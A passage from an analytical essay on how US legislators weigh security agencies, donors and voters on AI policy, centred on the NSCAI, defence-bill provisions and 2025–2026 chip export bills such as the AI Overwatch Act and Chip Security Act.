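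Campaign money could probably matter most by deterring legislators from sponsoring AI bills, but this effect is the hardest to observe because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. The available cases are mixed. Bores faced millions of dollars in attack adverts, and other potential sponsors will have noticed. But Lasher promised to pursue much the same agenda, members of both parties sponsored safety bills in September, and Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's audit law less than two weeks after Bores lost. A list of cases will tend to understate the deterrent because it leaves out politicians who quietly decided not to act. Researchers could measure the effect better by asking state legislators, in confidence, whether the prospect of an opposing super PAC had ever made them drop or weaken an AI bill, and by comparing the answers of those who plan to run for Congress with the answers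 of those who don't.

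## Security agencies and votes on chip exports

Most legislators know little about China's AI programme, and many of the people who know most work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A member who votes against both local opinion and the industry's money may be deferring to these experts. This explanation also covers deference to official expert bodies on AI and security, and to the Justice Department when it prosecutes chip smugglers. The Commerce Department is a borderline case, because it licenses chip exports but its secretary, Howard Lutnick, also carries out the president's trade policy.

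This section doesn't count the White House as a security agency. When Donald Trump or David Sacks says that a rule would help China, a legislator who agrees is deferring to the president, whatever the agencies think. The distinction is imperfect, because the president appoints the heads of the agencies and can dismiss them, which gives officials who disagree with him good reason to keep quiet.

Trump, Sacks and Ted Cruz have all argued that state AI laws weaken America against China, but no security agency appears to have said publicly that state safety laws harm national security. The closest statement is defence secretary Pete Hegseth's remark that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, but he didn't mention the states. Officials may have gone further in classified briefings, but voters can't judge claims made there.

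### An expert commission and the defence bill

The best-documented case of Congress taking official advice on AI is that of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created it through the fiscal year 2019 version of the defence authorisation act, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy. Members try to attach other measures to this bill because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, who included technology executives and were chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, calls its recommendations "a strategy for winning the AI era" and comes with draft legislation.

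Congress had started acting on the commission's advice before the final report came out. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (The Batch, 2021) reports, citing a former spokesperson for the commission, that lawmakers had put 19 of its recommendations into the defence act for 2021. These ranged from testing recruits' computational thinking to funding AI research outside the military. The article also claims that recommendations entered more than 190 laws in 2021, which can't be right, because Congress passed fewer laws than that on all subjects that year. The figure of 19 is more believable, though it comes from someone with an interest in the commission's success.

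Congress did less in the next defence act. One contributor to comments collected by CNAS (2021), a defence think tank, regretted that the act left out stronger measures on recruiting talent and more money for AI research infrastructure. Section 247 required the Pentagon to report on the commission's recommendations, including the funding for any work on them, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*. By one count, Congress and the executive together had carried out only about a fifth of the recommendations by December 2024, so Congress alone had carried out no more than that.

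The adopted recommendations that The Batch describes were also easy to support. They covered government training and spending, and gave companies little reason to lobby against them. A member could vote for them out of respect for the experts, to bring research funds home, or because they were in the defence bill.

The commission may have had more influence on chip policy, though not through votes. Its report called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export limits on chips and equipment without new legislation. Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission, was among the officials behind those controls, according to Transformer. Schmidt later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that worked with Gallup on its AI poll. Legislators who trust such a body are listening to the technology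 industry as well as to security specialists.

### A security argument for opposite policies

In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected limits on AI development because America would "lose our edge to China". Two months later he favoured limits on chip exports to China and told reporters that a consensus for them was developing in Congress, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The two positions are consistent, since both aim to preserve an American lead, but only the second requires the government to restrain companies.

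Both supporters and opponents of chip export controls appeal to the goal of beating China. When Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Chuck Schumer accused Trump of handing China "the technology it needs to win the AI race". Industry groups answered that export controls would hand the lead to competitors, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported. Their reasoning resembles Sacks's case for selling American chips abroad. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's lobbying.

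Security concerns can also support mandatory testing. A model that helps people build weapons or break into computer networks is dangerous whichever country built it, and a hostile government might steal it. Congress has accepted part of this reasoning for the military's own systems. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) points to section 1533 of the defence act for 2026, which covers methods for testing and assessing AI models, and connects it to a priority in Trump's AI Action Plan. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Many speed up adoption, but others require the Pentagon to set standards for its use of AI.

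Those requirements apply to the Pentagon. No federal law makes a company test a frontier model before selling it to the public, and Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill to give a federal board early access to such models. Most of Congress's successful AI legislation since ChatGPT's release has passed as part of the defence bill (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*), which favours rules about weapons, the military and China over rules about products.

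### The president's chip sales and the House committee

Chip exports offer a better test of the four accounts, because the president and many security-minded members of his party wanted different things. In 2025 members of both parties supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling abroad. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators dropped it from the defence act. Much of the industry wanted the defence act to preempt state AI laws, but negotiators left that out too.

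In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, with 25 percent going to the US government. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act that month. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compared the bill to congressional oversight of arms sales. Under the version that reached the committee, exporters would need a licence for chips above one threshold of computing power, and couldn't sell chips above a second, higher threshold to countries of concern. The ban would have covered Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least two years. Congress could also block a licence by passing a joint resolution, though the president could veto it.

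Sacks opposed the bill and shared a post that blamed it on "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic staff. On 21 January 2026 the committee approved it anyway, by 42 votes to 2 with one member voting present. Mast had told Sacks that he could recommend H200 sales to Trump, but that Mast would recommend against them, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

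A party-line vote at the same meeting makes it less clear that the committee chose security over the president. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangers national security, and Republicans rejected it. Mast argued that the statement ignored the security conditions on those sales, which his bill would write into law. A separate Democratic bill to ban H200 sales outright had not received a committee vote. Republicans were willing to claim a say over future sales and to ban chips that Trump was not then selling, but not to declare that the sale he had just approved was dangerous.

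The two Republicans who voted no were Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia. Neither explained his vote at the meeting. Barr was running for the Senate, and Trump's goodwill and the support of Leading the Future could both help his campaign. He has also warned that America is close to losing the AI race, and may have thought that selling chips was the better way to win it.

The agencies' position is less clear. The bill's original co-sponsors included Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, and the chairman of its subcommittee on the National Security Agency, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). Both see far more classified material than most members. Mast said his revised text drew on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration, but such help isn't an endorsement. Members, rather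 than the agencies, made the security case in public.

### From committee to the defence bill

In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A week later the committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track where advanced chips go. Roll Call gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote, which doesn't record names. Either way, nobody is on record against it. The indictment probably helped the bill. This is one of the few cases where a security agency's evidence was public just before members acted.

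The committee also approved the MATCH Act, which targets chipmaking machines. By mid-July, all three bills were in the Senate's version of the defence bill or in the large package of amendments accompanying it. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government objected.

| Bill | Main provision | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Lead senator |
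|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Temporary ban on Blackwell-class sales to China, and a 30-day window for Congress to block other licences | 42–2, one present | Jim Banks (R) |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or similar checks on exported chips | 42–0 or voice vote | Tom Cotton (R) |
| MATCH Act | Pressure on allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | Approved | Pete Ricketts (R) |

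Committee approval didn't guarantee a floor vote on any of the bills. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, urged leaders in September to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. It argued that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology would do harm. The White House said it already ran the strictest export controls in modern history. The defence bill was delayed until after the November election.

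### A warning and a scandal

The Next Web reported that three US security agencies issued a joint advisory in September 2026 accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale. The companies allegedly trained their own models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. If legislators defer to the agencies, an official warning like this should influence them.

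The advisory's effect on the chip bills is hard to find. The Senate had taken up the bills two months earlier, and the defence bill didn't move in the weeks after the advisory. Senate Democrats demanded votes that month, but they had Xi's visit as an occasion. The bills also address a different problem. A company copies a model by collecting its answers, which tracking chips wouldn't prevent, though having fewer chips would leave the company with less computing power for the training that follows. An advisory about copying is therefore a reason to restrict access to American models, and only indirectly a reason to restrict hardware.

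Events at Nvidia in November had a much more visible effect. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly stepped down after reports of his relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Within days, supporters of the three bills said Congress was now more likely to pass them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

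Trump supported Huang. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he phoned Huang twice during Huang's absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board. Senate Republicans still pursued the matter. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he declined to appear on 17 December.

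That same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the bills needed to join the final defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Negotiators had already weakened the bills. They had cut the Blackwell ban from at least two years to at least 18 months, and foreign firms such as the Dutch company ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from doing so as in an earlier text. As of 4 December leaders had not released the final text.

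Scott's change of position fits deference to security officials, fear of voters and bargaining about equally well. The intelligence agencies' suspicions were at the centre of the scandal, so in one sense the agencies supplied what the bills' supporters had lacked. But members reacted to press reports that any voter could read, and a suspected spy close to the head of a famous company is easier to campaign on than a licensing threshold. Democrats had also just won both chambers, and Schumer and Elizabeth Warren supported the bills, so Republicans could expect the bills to return in January, perhaps in a stricter form.

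The donor explanation doesn't fit this well. Banks told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his earlier bill. That lobbying succeeded in 2025 with the White House's help. A year later, Nvidia had lost its allies on the committees, whether or not it had stopped spending.

### What voters wanted on exports

Majorities of both parties favoured export controls in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll. The near-unanimous committee votes match both that opinion and the advice of most security specialists who commented, so it is impossible to tell from the votes whether members were following the public or the specialists.

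The vote on H200s is more informative. Republican members were more lenient than Democrats on this chip, which Trump wanted to sell, even though Republican voters in the poll were, if anything, more supportive of export controls than Democratic voters. If members had followed their own party's voters, Republicans should have been at least as strict as Democrats. The most likely reason they weren't is that Trump was their president, and Democrats had an equally partisan reason to attack the sale.

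Voters who support export controls in general may have no view on the H200. Nvidia reported that sales of that chip to China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and few people outside the industry could explain how it differs from a Blackwell. Members could therefore satisfy public opinion with a bill called the Chip Security Act, and settle the thresholds, the length of the ban and the exceptions with lobbyists and the administration.

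### Briefings that leave no record

Deference to security agencies is the hardest of the four accounts to test. Classified briefings have no public transcript, and a member who changes position after one can't say what was in it. Even the House's questioning of Huang, which lasted more than 11 hours, took place in private. Researchers can see who sits on the intelligence and armed services committees, but members who already worry about China ask for those seats, so they aren't a random sample.

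Members of the House Intelligence Committee may support chip controls more than their colleagues do because of secret briefings, or because they held that view before joining. Suppose 70 percent of the committee's Republicans support controls, against 50 percent of other House Republicans. If 65 percent of the committee's Republicans supported controls before they joined, and support among other Republicans rose from 45 to 50 percent over the same years, then both groups moved by five points and the briefings made no visible difference. A researcher could run this comparison with members' records of sponsoring bills, but only a few members join the committee in each Congress, so a modest effect would be easy to miss.

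Influence also runs from Congress to the agencies. Congress told the commission on AI to examine national competitiveness, and the commission produced a plan for winning the competition. Lawmakers control the Pentagon's budget and can summon its leaders, so officials have reason to stress the threats that committee chairs already care about. When an agency's warning matches a senator's speech, the agency may have shaped the warning to fit the senator's views.

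Members of Congress also don't simply accept what the Pentagon tells them. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the department. Warren and Banks had urged the Commerce Department to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's export licences in March 2026, eight months before the spying allegations came out. For members like them, official suspicions supported a position they already held.
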